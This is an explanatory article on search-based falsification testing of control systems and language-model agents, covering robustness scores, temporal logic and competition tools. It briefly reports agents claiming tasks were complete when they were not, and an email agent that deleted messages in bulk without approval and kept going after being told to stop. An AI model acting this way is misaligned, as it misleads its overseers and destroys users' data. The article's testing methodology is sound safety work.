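# Testing AI systems by searching for inputs that cause system-level failures

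## The system under test, its environment and its failures

Search-based testing looks for conditions under which an AI system fails. A tester runs the complete system repeatedly in a simulated environment, using the results so far to choose new environment settings that are more likely to make the system break a stated requirement. The method developed in work on control software for cars, aircraft and industrial plants. Researchers now apply versions of it to software agents built on language models, and most of the vocabulary applies to both kinds of system.

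*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera sends images to a neural network, the network detects obstacles, and a controller sets the brakes based on the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle. In an email agent, a language model reads the user's instruction and writes a command, such as a search or a deletion. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the command and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats.

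In both cases the *system under test* is the whole assembly: camera, network, controller and vehicle, or model, harness and tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

Everything outside the system under test is its environment. The car's environment includes the road, the weather and other traffic, and the agent's includes the mailbox and the people who write to it. *Environment parameters* are the environment settings that a tester can vary, and a *scenario* assigns a value to every one of them. A scenario for the car might be a wet road, low sun, a speed of 50 km/h and a stationary grey van 60 metres ahead. A scenario for the agent might be an inbox of 4,000 messages and an instruction to suggest deletions but wait for approval.

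Both systems work in a *closed loop*, which means that their actions change the environment and the changed environment determines their next inputs. Braking shortens the distance the car still covers, so the next camera image differs from the one it would have taken at full speed. Deleting a message changes what the next mailbox search returns. A *simulator* is the program that computes these changes. Dreossi and colleagues write it as a function that takes the current state s, the current input u and the time t, and returns the next state:

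sₖ₊₁ = sim(sₖ, uₖ, tₖ)

Applying the function repeatedly produces a *trajectory*, the record of states, observations and actions in one run. For the email agent, the simulator can be a test mail server filled with invented messages.

A failure is a trajectory that violates a stated requirement. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that such requirements usually concern the system and its environment jointly. For example, "do not collide with pedestrians" has no meaning for a car without pedestrians. For a software agent, the state of the environment matters more than the agent's account of it. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that announces a successful booking, where the tester should check whether the reservation exists in the database. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty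 AI researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts, file systems and permission to run commands. In several cases, the agents reported a task as complete when the state of the underlying system did not match their report.

### Component errors and system failures

The usual measure of an image classifier is its error rate, the share of test images that are false positives or false negatives. Suppose the braking car's network gets 100 of 10,000 images wrong. If those errors fall on scattered single frames, the network misses the van in one image and finds it in the next, and the car brakes a fraction of a second late. If all 100 misclassified images show grey vans against low sun, the car may not brake for such a van at all. The error rate is 1% in both cases because it doesn't measure how errors cluster in time or whether they occur when the controller depends on the network's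 output.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of networks to predict steering angles. They measured each network's prediction error on recorded driving and its success at navigating a simulated town with traffic. The two scores correlated only weakly, and two networks with identical prediction error could drive very differently. Part of their explanation is that a small but persistent error in one direction takes a car off the road, whereas random errors that cancel out make it wobble around its path.

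Recorded data is also limited to the situations that an expert driver got into. A system that drives for itself gets into situations that its own actions create, including those that follow its small mistakes, and the recording may contain nothing similar. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this limitation first among the reasons why the two kinds of score disagree.

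Better measures narrow the gap between results on recorded data and closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for driving systems scored both on recordings and in closed-loop simulation. Among seven systems, the distance between planned and recorded paths did not predict closed-loop performance. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score. A newer measure, which checks each planned path for collisions, road departures and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance across eight systems. SafeDrive still ranked third on that measure but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which lowered SafeDrive's score only slightly on recordings but much more in a simulation that penalizes slow driving.

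Eight systems is a small sample, and the numbers come from different papers. Even with a perfect correlation, testers would still need closed-loop tests. The correlation would show which system drives better on average, but a tester who wants to repair a system needs to know which scenario makes it crash.

Small error rates per step can also make language-model agents fail often on long tasks. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman (2026) in an interview for *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over a 20-step workflow. If every error made the task fail and errors were independent, such an agent would finish 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its tasks. But an agent can notice and repair a mistake, and one early misreading can spoil every later step, so the actual rate could be well above or below 36% and can only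 be measured by running the whole system.

A system can also fail after successful trials. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent built with the OpenClaw software to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action without her approval. Goldman reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. On her real inbox the agent began deleting messages in bulk and continued after she ordered it to stop. Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), says the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, a step in which the harness condenses earlier text to fit the model's limited working context, and that the agent lost her original instruction as a result. This is one user's account of one incident, but if it is right, the decisive environment parameter was the size of the inbox, and the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

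### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide testing into three tasks. A scenario x occurs in actual use with probability p(x) and results in the trajectory f(x). The set of trajectories that satisfy the requirement is ψ. 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Formula | Question for someone deciding on deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsification | find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ | Can the system break the requirement at all? |
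| Most-likely failure analysis | x* = arg max p(x), subject to f(x) ∉ ψ | Which failing scenario is the most probable in use? |
| Failure probability estimation | P(fail) = Σ p(x) · 1[f(x) ∉ ψ], over all x | How often will the system fail, and is that rare enough? |

(When parameters vary continuously, as speed and distance do, p(x) is a density and an integral replaces the sum.)

The answers can differ sharply. For example, a braking system might have 501 failing scenarios, one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and 500 with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each. Falsification succeeds when it finds any of the 501. Most-likely failure analysis returns the scenario at 1 in 10,000. The failure probability is 0.0001 + 500 × 0.00001 = 0.0051, or about one run in 196. Repairing only the most likely failure lowers that figure from 0.51% to 0.50%. Someone who knows only that a failure exists cannot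 distinguish this system from one that fails once in a billion runs.

Estimation therefore gives the most information. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that it also produces the other two results, since a method that maps the failures and their probabilities has found some failures and can identify the most likely one. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticizes falsification algorithms because they tend to converge on one failure, often the most severe or the most probable, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

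Falsification has the compensating advantage of not needing the distribution p(x). Corso and colleagues say that experts can supply p(x) or that testers can learn it from data. For road traffic, testers can start from recordings. The probability of a given combination of inbox, instruction and incoming mail is much harder to estimate, and users change their habits once they have an agent. An error in p(x) distorts the estimated failure probability and may change which failure counts as the most likely. It does not invalidate a counterexample, which is a scenario that falsification has found, together with its violating trajectory.

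The formulas also assume that the same scenario x always gives the same trajectory f(x). Language-model agents usually break this assumption, because the model picks its words partly at random. A tester can count the random choices as part of x. Alternatively, the tester can replace the 1-or-0 term in the estimation formula with the probability that scenario x ends in failure, and estimate that probability by running each scenario several times.

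### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

A tester's choice of method depends on how much of the system they can inspect. With *black-box* access, the tester chooses a scenario and observes what happens. With *white-box* access, the tester has a description of the internals precise enough to analyze mathematically. *Gray-box* access lies between the two. For instance, Dreossi and colleagues treat most of the braking car as opaque, but they know which part is the image classifier and can query it separately.

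Corso and colleagues also count a system as a black box when its model is too complex to reason about explicitly, so a neural network with millions or billions of parameters qualifies even if the tester has all its weights. The simulator can be a black box too. A Stanford AI Lab article describes tests of an aircraft collision avoidance system in which the testers found failures even though they could not see the simulator's state and controlled events only through the seed of its random number generator. This setup suits companies that want outside testing without revealing their designs.

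More access mainly saves search effort. A black-box tester of Yue's agent could have found the failure by trying inboxes of many sizes. A gray-box tester who had read the harness code would have known the text length at which compaction starts, and could have begun with inboxes just over that length.

### Counterexamples and proofs

Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that a system meets its requirement in every scenario. Falsification means searching for a single scenario in which the system fails to meet it. Such a counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the system is correct, and anyone with the same simulator and random seed can replay it.

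Proving most systems of interest correct is infeasible because a proof has to cover everything that could happen. Dreossi and colleagues calculate that a single frame from a 1,000 by 600 pixel color camera could be any of 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different images, a number with more than four million digits. Scenarios also unfold over time, so the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. Engineers have verified properties of small neural networks, but Dreossi and colleagues conclude that for the kind of system they study, "one cannot expect to prove system correctness".

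Because this kind of testing gives up proof, a search that finds no failure does not by itself show that the system is safe. Ten thousand runs in clear weather, for example, do not test the system in fog. An agent whose behavior varies can also pass by chance. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task has a 42% chance of passing three attempts in a row. If a tester draws runs at random from p(x), the results support a statistical bound on the failure probability. A search that steers toward suspected trouble needs a correction to give such a bound, because its scenarios no longer occur in their natural proportions. The Stanford AI Lab article lists among the field's open problems how sure one can be that a system is safe after a search has found no failure.

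A counterexample proves that a failure exists in the tested model, but the model may be wrong. For example, a simulator that understates tire grip will produce crashes that no real car would have. A proof about a faulty model has the same weakness. Counterexamples are also limited because a finite run can refute only some requirements. A run can show that a forbidden event happened, but not that a car would never have reached its destination, because the car might have arrived a minute after the simulation stopped. Testers avoid this problem by adding a deadline. If the car must arrive within 100 seconds, a 100-second run is enough to show whether it met the requirement.

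### From control software to neural networks

Software tools for falsification date from about 2010. Their designers wrote requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time, and scored each trajectory by its robustness, a number that falls below zero when the system violates the requirement. *S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) presented a toolbox that searches for the trajectory with the lowest robustness in models built with Simulink, a standard program for designing control software. In a demonstration, the toolbox found starting temperatures and an input signal that let a room in a ten-room building fall below its minimum permitted temperature. Breach, which Donzé published in 2010, could compute robustness but could not yet falsify arbitrary Simulink models, according to Annapureddy and colleagues; the French laboratory Verimag now lists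 falsification among its uses. In 2017 Dreossi and colleagues used Breach as one half of what they describe as the first method for falsifying temporal-logic requirements of closed-loop systems with machine-learning components, including deep neural networks. An annual competition has compared falsification tools on shared benchmark problems since 2017, according to Corso and colleagues. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a textbook with an announced release date of 10 November 2026, covers falsification and failure probability estimation alongside formal methods.

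## Turning a requirement into a score to minimize

Falsification uses the results of earlier scenarios to choose each new one, but pass/fail results provide little guidance. Suppose a car must stay below 120 mph, and two test runs peak at 60 and 119 mph. Both pass, so the results give no reason to try more scenarios like the second. Until it finds a failure, a search that uses only pass/fail results does no better than random sampling.

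Many falsification tools use some form of *hill climbing*, in which they repeatedly change the inputs and favor changes that improve a score. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) points out that true/false evaluation does not suit such algorithms. It credits Fainekos and Pappas (2006) with making the approach possible through a graded alternative called robustness, which measures the distance from a violation.

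Industrial requirements often lack such a score. At Volvo, test engineers could write a requirement as a block diagram that outputs 1 while the system complies and 0 once it does not. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) presents a translator that turns these diagrams into formulas with a robustness value, so engineers can keep the notation they know.

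### Signal temporal logic

The formulas belong to *signal temporal logic* (STL), the version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed. Its simplest formulas compare a quantity with a limit. For "speed at most 120", the margin is h = 120 − speed, and the condition holds while h is at least zero. Larger requirements combine such conditions with a few operators. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any two formulas, ρ is robustness, and a and b are times in seconds.

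| Formula | Meaning at time t | Robustness at time t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h ≥ 0 | The quantity is within its limit | h(t) |
| not φ | φ is false | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | Both are true | min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| φ or ψ | At least one is true | max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ is true at every moment from t+a to t+b | Minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some moment from t+a to t+b | Maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |

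"And" takes the minimum because one broken condition breaks the whole. "Always" is a long "and" over time. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues write out a 10-second requirement checked every hundredth of a second. It has 1,001 "and" signs and more than 31,000 characters, yet its robustness equals that of the one-line "always" formula. The other two operators follow from "not". For instance, "φ or ψ" means that φ and ψ are not both false, so its robustness is −min(−a, −b) = max(a, b), where a and b are the robustness of φ and ψ. STL also has an "until" operator, for requirements such as "keep the brake on until the car has stopped".

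A tester evaluates the whole formula at time 0. A positive result means the run met the requirement, and a negative result means it failed. If the result is exactly zero, the verdict depends on whether the requirement permits the limit itself. The braking car that Dreossi and colleagues tested must always stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle. Its robustness is the smallest distance in the run minus 5, so a closest approach of 7.5 metres scores 2.5 and one of 3 metres scores −2. The score is a distance, not a probability, so a run that scores 0.1 came close to failing, but the score doesn't measure how often such runs occur in use.

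### A worked example: the requirement AT1

The annual falsification competition includes a model of a car with an automatic transmission. One of its requirements, AT1, limits the car's speed to 120 for the first 20 seconds:

always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)

Applying the table gives

ρ = min over t in [0,20] of (120 − speed(t)) = 120 − (peak speed in the first 20 seconds)

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through two test inputs for a simulated car. The car starts at rest, and the simulation lasts 50 seconds. The tester controls the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. A continuous signal could take infinitely many shapes, so the tester sets the throttle at only seven evenly spaced times and the brake at three, and a smooth curve connects the settings. Each test input is therefore a list of ten numbers.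 The brake stays at zero in both inputs.

| Seven throttle settings | Peak speed in first 20 s | Robustness | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 119.6 | +0.42 | Satisfied |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 120.2 | −0.21 | Violated |

The settings are about 8.3 seconds apart, so the third applies at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25. In the near miss, the throttle begins to close at 16.7 seconds, so the car accelerates slightly less just before the 20-second window ends. A pass/fail verdict would be the same for this run as for one in which the car never moves. Robustness is 120 for the stationary car and 0.42 for the near miss, which is a good reason to search near the latter.

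Only a small region of inputs violates AT1. In the 2026 competition, random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*).

### Where the score misleads

Minimum and maximum each keep one value and discard the rest. For AT1, the last two throttle settings apply at about 42 and 50 seconds, long after the window closes, so changing them doesn't affect the score. The score can also stay the same when an input does matter. If a change brings the car closer to its limit at every moment except the worst one, the minimum doesn't change.

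The operators also make the slope of the score change abruptly when, as a tester gradually varies an input, the smallest margin switches from one condition to another. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues add that the score can have several separate low points, so a search may settle in one where robustness is still positive. They say this is why falsification tools commonly use search methods that need no derivatives.

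A larger problem arises when a requirement combines quantities with different units. Suppose a car must keep its speed below 120 and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute. If the speed is 115 and the engine turns at 4,550, each quantity is about 4% below its limit, but the margins are 5 and 200, so the score is min(5, 200) = 5. If the next scenario raises the engine to 4,740 at the same speed, the engine is almost at its limit, but the score is still min(5, 10) = 5. At this speed, the engine affects the score only within 5 revolutions per minute of its limit. Until then, the score doesn't guide the search toward scenarios that strain the engine.

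Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the *scale problem* in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. The score for an "or" is the larger of two numbers, so the smaller one has no effect. Another competition requirement, AT6a, states that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so a run that peaks at 3,400 revolutions per minute and a speed of 30 scores max(400, 5) = 400, and the speed doesn't affect the score. Zhang and colleagues note that most industrial requirements have this form, in which a trigger must lead to a response. Switching from revolutions per minute to revolutions per hour multiplies the engine's margin by 60 and makes the problem worse.

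Zhang and colleagues argue that replacing minimum and maximum with addition and multiplication does not solve this problem. In the earlier example, adding the margins gives 205, most of which comes from the engine. Dividing each margin by a typical range would help, but the useful range is the one that trajectories cover during the search, which the tester of a black-box system may not know in advance.

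The score also depends on how the tester phrases the requirement. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues discuss a car that must stay below 50 km/h in third gear or lower and below 200 km/h otherwise. A tester can write this in two logically equivalent ways:

- (low gear and speed < 50) or (not low gear and speed < 200)
- (if low gear, then speed < 50) and (if not low gear, then speed < 200)

Suppose the car is in second gear at 40 km/h. The margin for "third gear or lower" is 3 − 2 = 1, and the speed margins are 10 and 160. The "or" version scores max(min(1, 10), min(−1, 160)) = 1, and the "and" version scores min(max(−1, 10), max(1, 160)) = 10. If the car speeds up to 45 km/h in the same gear, the "and" score falls to 5 and the "or" score stays at 1. The two versions always agree on whether the car has failed, but here only the "and" version gives the search a score that falls as the car gets closer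 to failing.

Standard robustness also doesn't account for timing. If a car must reach a speed of 100 within 20 seconds, a run that peaks at 105 after 6 seconds scores the same as one that peaks at 105 after 19, even though the later run almost missed the deadline. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) calls the standard score a "vertical margin" and adds averaged temporal operators, whose scores also reflect timing.

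### Alternative scores and extra guidance

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tried an additive score, in which margins other than the smallest also count. On a set of benchmark models, they compared it with a score that uses minimum and maximum. Which score worked better depended on both the model and the requirement.

**Mixing numbers with true/false values.** ForeSee, one of the competition tools, avoids comparing margins in different units by evaluating one part of the formula numerically and the others only as true or false. In the example with margins of 5 and 200, ForeSee can evaluate the engine condition numerically. The speed condition is true, so the score is the engine's margin, which falls from 200 to 10 as the engine speeds up. If the speed condition became false, the requirement would be broken and the search would end.

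An "or" is harder because every part has to fail. Suppose ForeSee picks the speed part of AT6a. Whenever the engine exceeds 3,000 revolutions, the requirement holds at any speed, so the score is infinite. Once the search finds runs with a slow enough engine, the speed margin guides it. If ForeSee had picked the engine part instead, the score would be infinite until the speed reached 35.

The best choice is not known in advance, so ForeSee learns it. It treats the formula as a tree in which each path leads to one basic condition, and runs a short search for each path. It then runs more simulations on the paths where the score has dropped by the largest fraction, and occasionally returns to the others. Because it compares fractions, the units of the scores do not matter. The method helps little when every part of the formula is hard to violate and all of them must fail together, because lowering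 the score of any single part is then not a good way to direct the search.

**Scoring each step.** A tester can also choose inputs during a run. CRLFal, which entered the competition in 2026, does this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Using the robustness of a complete run as the reward would give CRLFal a single reward at the end, with no indication of which action led to it.

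Computing robustness continuously during the run does not fully solve this. In *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) show why with a vehicle whose speed must always stay below 10. They track the best robustness the run could still achieve. This number drops below zero at time 20, when the vehicle breaks the limit, and reaches −5 at time 30. It then stays at −5, although the vehicle returns below the limit at time 35 and breaks it again between times 40 and 45.

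A falsifier stops at the first violation, but the running score can stop changing before then. Suppose a car under AT1 reaches 100, slows to 70 and accelerates again to 95. The running score stays at 20 from the first peak onward, so a learner gets no credit for accelerating again. The *causation distance* avoids this problem by measuring how far the current moment is from contributing to a violation. For AT1 it is 120 minus the current speed, which gives 20, then 50, then 25. Khandait and colleagues report that CRLFal computes such information after every step and uses it as the reward.

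Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications…*, use the same distance for the opposite purpose, to train controllers that satisfy a requirement. The distance can depend on earlier moments as well as the current one, so they give the learner the last several states instead of only the latest. It can also jump suddenly, so they replace it with a smooth approximation.

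Their definition also limits what step rewards can do. If a car must reach a speed of 100 within 20 seconds, the distance to a violation stays at its maximum until the time is up, because the car could still succeed. For such deadlines, step rewards give no more information during the run than a score given at the end. The causation distance also doesn't remove the scale problem, because it still uses minimum and maximum.

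**Showing where the score came from.** LLM-Falsifier, the tool that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built, keeps standard robustness and adds an explanation. A language model proposes each new input, and its prompt includes the *critical time*, the moment that determined the score. The tool finds this moment by working through the formula:

1. For a basic condition, the critical time is the moment at which the tool evaluates it.
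2. "Not" leaves the critical time unchanged.
3. For "and", it is the critical time of the part with the lower robustness.
4. For "always", the tool finds the moment at which the inner formula scores lowest and takes the inner formula's critical time there. For "eventually", it does the same with the highest score.

The last rule matters when one temporal operator sits inside another. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example always[0,10] eventually[1,3] (x ≥ 0), which requires that at every moment in the first 10 seconds, x will be non-negative at some point between 1 and 3 seconds later. In their trajectory, the inner "eventually" formula scores lowest at 2 seconds, but that score comes from the value of x at 3 seconds, so the critical time is 3 seconds. Slightly lowering x at that point reduced robustness from 0.6 to 0.54.

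For the near miss on AT1, the prompt includes the speed behind the score of 0.419, which was 119.6 at 20 seconds, and labels each input, for example as the throttle level at a given time. From this the model can infer that the car needs more speed by 20 seconds and that the throttle supplies it, which a list of ten unlabeled numbers would not show. But the critical time comes from the same minimum as the score. If the speed margin is 5 and the engine margin is 200, the critical time is when the speed margin was smallest, even if the engine came closest to its limit at another time.

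**Adding an engineer's knowledge.** ATheNA lets engineers write a second score by hand. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, combine the two as

f = p · f_auto + (1 − p) · f_manual

where f_auto is robustness and p, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. Their example of a manual score for a speed limit is the average brake value minus the average throttle value. Minimizing it means more throttle and less braking, which makes excessive speed more likely. This score keeps changing in places where robustness is flat.

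However, the sign of the combined score no longer reliably shows whether the car violated the requirement. The near miss on AT1 has an average throttle of about 42 and no braking, so its manual score is about −42. With p = 0.5, the combined score is about −21, even though the car satisfied the requirement. A tester who combines the raw numbers must therefore check robustness separately before reporting a violation. The scale problem also returns, since 42 is much larger than the robustness of 0.42.

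For the competition, ATheNA's developers gave robustness a weight of 0.4 on AT1. Their manual score rewards a high minimum throttle during the first 17 seconds and a low maximum brake during the first 25. Both example inputs keep the throttle at or near 100 for those 17 seconds, so the manual score barely distinguishes them. The manual score can lead the search to the right area, but the search then needs robustness to distinguish the near miss from the failure.

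Formica and colleagues warn that manual scores are biased and may concentrate the search where there are no failures. Writing these scores also takes considerable knowledge of the system, and Khandait and colleagues report that the developers reverse-engineered each model to do it. For AT51, a requirement on first gear, the manual score gives robustness a weight of zero. It instead steers the search toward heavy braking and toward 35%, 0% and 50% for the first three throttle settings, so the engineers have already supplied much of the input the search is meant to find.

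### Requirements that a better score cannot fix

In the near miss on AT1, the car exceeds 120 shortly after the 20-second window closes. If exceeding 120 is dangerous at any time, this run is a failure even though it satisfies AT1. Smoother scores, step rewards and critical times would all help a search violate AT1 as written, but none would reveal that its window is too short. The tester has to change the requirement. With a 50-second window, both example inputs are counterexamples.

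Other requirements have no natural margin. AT51 to AT54 state, roughly, that the car must stay in a gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. The car is either in third gear or not, so if a tester codes true as +1 and false as −1, the formulas in the table can only return +1 or −1, which is again just pass or fail. Sometimes the tester can use a substitute. Here, they could measure how long the car stays in each gear and subtract 2.5, so that a shift after 2.6 seconds scores 0.1.

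Substitutes are harder to find for software agents. Summer Yue's email agent had to wait for her approval before deleting anything. The number of messages deleted without approval would measure how bad a violation was, but it is zero in every run that complies, so it cannot show which of those runs came closest to a violation. A judge (a program, model or person that decides from a trajectory whether an agent failed) could grade how close the agent came, but the grade would be the judge's assessment, not a distance computed from the requirement.

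## Search algorithms for simulated physical systems

After giving each run a robustness score, the tester has to choose which scenario to simulate next. Search algorithms differ mainly in what they store from earlier runs and how they use it to make that choice. Most work on a fixed-length list of numbers, so the tester first has to represent any continuous signal, such as throttle position over 50 seconds, as such a list.

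### From a signal to a list of numbers

The simplest way is to divide a run of length T into k equal intervals and hold the input constant within each one:

u(t) = uⱼ for jT/k ≤ t < (j + 1)T/k, where j = 0, 1, …, k − 1

The k values are the signal's *control points*, and a system with m inputs needs k × m of them. The annual falsification competition, ARCH-COMP, includes a model of five cars that follow one another. The tester controls the first car's throttle and brake, which can both change every 5 seconds in a 100-second run, so an input consists of 20 × 2 = 40 numbers. A tester can also connect the control points with a curve, as in the ten-number inputs for AT1, the requirement that a car's speed stay within 120 for 20 seconds.

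More control points can represent more signals, but they make the search space much larger. If each control point could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁰ inputs with ten control points and 10⁴⁰ with forty. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a two-level search in which an outer loop varies the number of control points and an inner loop looks for the worst input with that number of points.

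The choice of input format also affects how hard failures are to find. Khandait and colleagues report results for the competition's free format, in which each team places its own control points, and its fixed format, in which inputs stay constant over prescribed intervals. Random sampling violated AT51, the requirement on first gear, in one of ten trials in the free format and in all ten in the fixed format, where it took 20.5 simulations on average. AT52, the same requirement for second gear, was harder in the fixed format, where random sampling took an average of 74.1 simulations, compared with 4.1 in the free format. Results in one format are therefore weak evidence about the other, even for the same car and requirement.

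### Searching over complete inputs

*Uniform random sampling* draws every control point independently from its permitted range and doesn't use earlier results to choose later tests. If a fraction v of all inputs violates the requirement, the method needs 1/v tests on average. In the fixed format it needed 1.5 simulations on average to violate AT53, the requirement on third gear, which suggests that about two-thirds of all inputs violate it. Its ten trials on AT1 found no violation in a total of 15,000 simulations. If one input in 1,000 violated AT1, the chance of this result would be 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 million.

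*Simulated annealing* stores one current input and its score. It changes this input at random and simulates the result. If the score falls, the new input replaces the old one. If the score rises from c to c′, the new input still replaces the old one with probability

exp(−β(c′ − c))

where β controls how strict the search is. Suppose a change raises the AT1 score from 3 to 4. With β = 1, the search accepts it 37% of the time, and with β = 5 less than 1% of the time. Accepting some worse inputs lets the search leave a low point where robustness is still positive.

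This rule depends on the units of the score. If the score measures engine speed, a rise of 50 revolutions per minute has an acceptance probability of exp(−50) at β = 1, so the search would almost never accept it. The search also keeps no record of the points it has moved away from. ATheNA, which combines simulated annealing with scores engineers write by hand, found no violation of AT1 in either format.

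*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped probability distribution, simulates them and ranks them by score. It then moves the center of the distribution toward the best inputs and stretches the distribution in the directions that brought improvement. For example, if more throttle helps only when braking is light, later batches will tend to combine more throttle with light braking.

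CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying every score by 60 does not affect it. But the ranking contains no information where all scores are equal. The distribution can also shrink around a low point that is not a failure. The competition tool ForeSee uses CMA-ES because its developers found that CMA-ES outperformed other optimizers. ForeSee succeeded in eight of ten trials on AT1, after 472.6 simulations on average.

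*Bayesian optimization* fits a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the tests so far. For any untested input, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is small near inputs already simulated. One common rule picks the input with the lowest plausible score, for example the prediction minus twice the uncertainty. Suppose input A has a predicted score of 4 with an uncertainty of 1, and input B has a predicted score of 6 with an uncertainty of 5. The rule gives 2 for A and −4 for B, so the search simulates B even though A has the lower predicted score.

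Choosing inputs this carefully is useful when each simulation takes a lot of time or computation. According to Corso and colleagues, the method's main weakness is that Gaussian processes scale poorly to many dimensions and many tests. They also work best when similar inputs have similar scores, and a gear change can give similar inputs different scores. ConBO-LS, the competition's Bayesian entry, samples 100 inputs before choosing more one at a time. It found a violation of AT1 in five of ten fixed-format trials, using an average of 1,131.7 simulations in those five.

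A surrogate can also imitate the system itself. ARIsTEO, built for models that need hours per simulation, works in a loop:

1. It runs the real model and fits a fast approximation to the recorded inputs and outputs.
2. It searches the approximation for a violation, which costs little.
3. It runs the violating input on the real model.
4. If the real model also fails, the search ends. Otherwise the tool adds the new run to its data, refits the approximation and returns to step 2.

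*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents FlexiFal, which offers two kinds of surrogate. The first is a neural network, which FlexiFal can attack using the many existing programs for attacking neural networks. If the real system does not fail on the resulting input, FlexiFal excludes that input and attacks again.

The second is a decision tree that predicts robustness from the control points. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, such as those with the first throttle setting above 90 and the first brake setting below 10. FlexiFal picks a leaf with predicted robustness below zero, or the leaf whose prediction is closest to zero if there is none, and simulates inputs from it. If none of these inputs causes a failure, it collects more data and builds a new tree.

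Step 3 of the loop catches failures that exist only in the surrogate. It misses inputs that make the real system fail but that the surrogate predicts are safe, because nothing directs the search to simulate them. Building a surrogate also uses simulations that an easy problem doesn't need. FlexiFal used 75 simulations on AT53, where random sampling needed 1.5.

### Building an input step by step

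The methods described so far choose the whole input before the run begins. A search can instead build the input in stages and reuse promising early stages.

*Tree search* stores a branching record of partial inputs. In a *rapidly-exploring random tree*, each node is a state the simulator has reached. The search picks a random target state, finds the stored state closest to it and tries an input that leads toward the target. This spreads the tests widely. According to the Stanford AI Lab article, it found complicated movements of the car in front that made an adaptive cruise control fail. However, the tester needs access to the simulator's state and a sensible measure of distance between states, which is hard to define when a state mixes speeds, angles and gears. Long runs are also difficult because the tree may need very many branches to reach a failure.

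*Monte Carlo tree search* needs less access. It records how often it has tried each partial input and how well the resulting runs scored. Each new test follows the branches with the highest average score, after adding a bonus for rarely tried branches, and then completes the run at random. Corso and colleagues consider it useful for safety testing because it has succeeded on problems with many steps.

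A third variant, Las Vegas tree search, starts with long segments and extreme values, such as full throttle for many seconds, and later tries shorter segments and more moderate values. It relies on the observation that extreme inputs break systems more often.

*Automata learning* builds a small state machine that imitates the system. The competition tool FalCAuN restricts the car's throttle to 0, 50 or 100 and its brake to 0 or 325, and lets them change every 2 seconds. It also groups each output's values into a few ranges, such as speed above or below 120. It then builds the machine from test runs. Each state lists the output and next state for each of the six input combinations. A model checker searches the machine for a path that violates the requirement, and FalCAuN runs that path's inputs on the real system. The same machine can be used to check several requirements.

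The six combinations allow 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, sequences in 20 seconds. FalCAuN found a violation of AT1 in all ten free-format trials, after 448 simulations each. But it cannot find a failure that needs a throttle of 70, and it cannot handle requirements with very short time limits, such as 0.05 seconds. Because it checks outputs only at intervals, the organizers could not confirm some of the violations it reported.

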